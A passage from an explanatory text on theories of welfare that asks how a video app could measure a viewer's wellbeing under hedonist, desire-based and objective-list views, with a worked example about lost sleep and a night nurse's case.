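| Pleasure | Weak evidence, since people can keep watching without enjoying it | The most direct evidence | Evidence of how the evening felt, if the viewer remembers it well |
| Getting what one wants | Evidence of what the viewer wanted at that hour | Evidence only as far as the viewer wants to feel good | Evidence of what the viewer wants on reflection |
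| Health, knowledge, friendship and the like | Evidence of lost sleep | Evidence of at most one good among several | Evidence if the viewer has noticed what the evening cost |

An error-related potential is hardly evidence of welfare on any of these views, since it shows little more than that the person noticed something surprising. A pulse or a smile might support the mood ratings, but that would make it direct evidence of welfare only on the first view.

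If pleasure is what counts, the app has to measure it for long enough to include later effects. Suppose the videos raise the viewer's mood from 6 to 7 for two hours, and the lost sleep lowers it from 6 to 5.5 for the 15 hours that the viewer is awake the next day. The evening gains 2 point-hours and the next day loses 7.5. Asking about the viewer's mood after each clip would record only the gain. The sum also assumes that the steps between points are equal, so anyone who holds that pleasure is what counts needs to answer Bond and Lang's objection.

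On the second view, somebody has to decide which desire counts when the viewer wants another clip at eleven at night but wishes at eight the next morning that they had slept. One common answer is the desire the viewer would have if well informed. The app could then show the viewer how they usually rate the mornings after a late night, and ask what time they want to stop. Bernheim and colleagues hold a version of this view in which people ultimately want only certain states of mind. They accept that this leaves out anything a person never becomes aware of. If the friendly strangers who comment on the viewer's posts are all automated accounts, and the viewer never finds out, then on their version the viewer has lost nothing. Someone who thinks the viewer wants real friends, not just the feeling of having them, would say the viewer has lost a lot, and no survey of the viewer's mood or satisfaction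 would detect that loss.

On the third view, reports are only part of the evidence. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, takes a similar approach to measuring wellbeing, without committing to a philosophical theory. Its guidelines treat people's feelings and evaluations as one component of wellbeing, alongside others such as income, health, knowledge, safety and social connections. Within that component, they separate how people judge their lives, how they feel, and whether they find what they do worthwhile. The viewer could have enjoyed the evening and still found it worthless, and a single question about satisfaction would not distinguish the two. To assess the other components, the app would need other records, such as how long the viewer slept.

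A developer doesn't always have to choose between these views. If the viewer feels worse for most of the next day, wants at seven in the evening to stop at ten, and is sleeping five hours a night, every one of these views counts against another hour of clips. The night nurse's case is harder because she enjoys her two hours of videos, feels fine afterwards, and still wants them when the app shows her how much sleep she loses. On the first two views, she should have her videos. Someone who puts health first might still want the app to stop, but would have to justify that to her without relying on her ratings.
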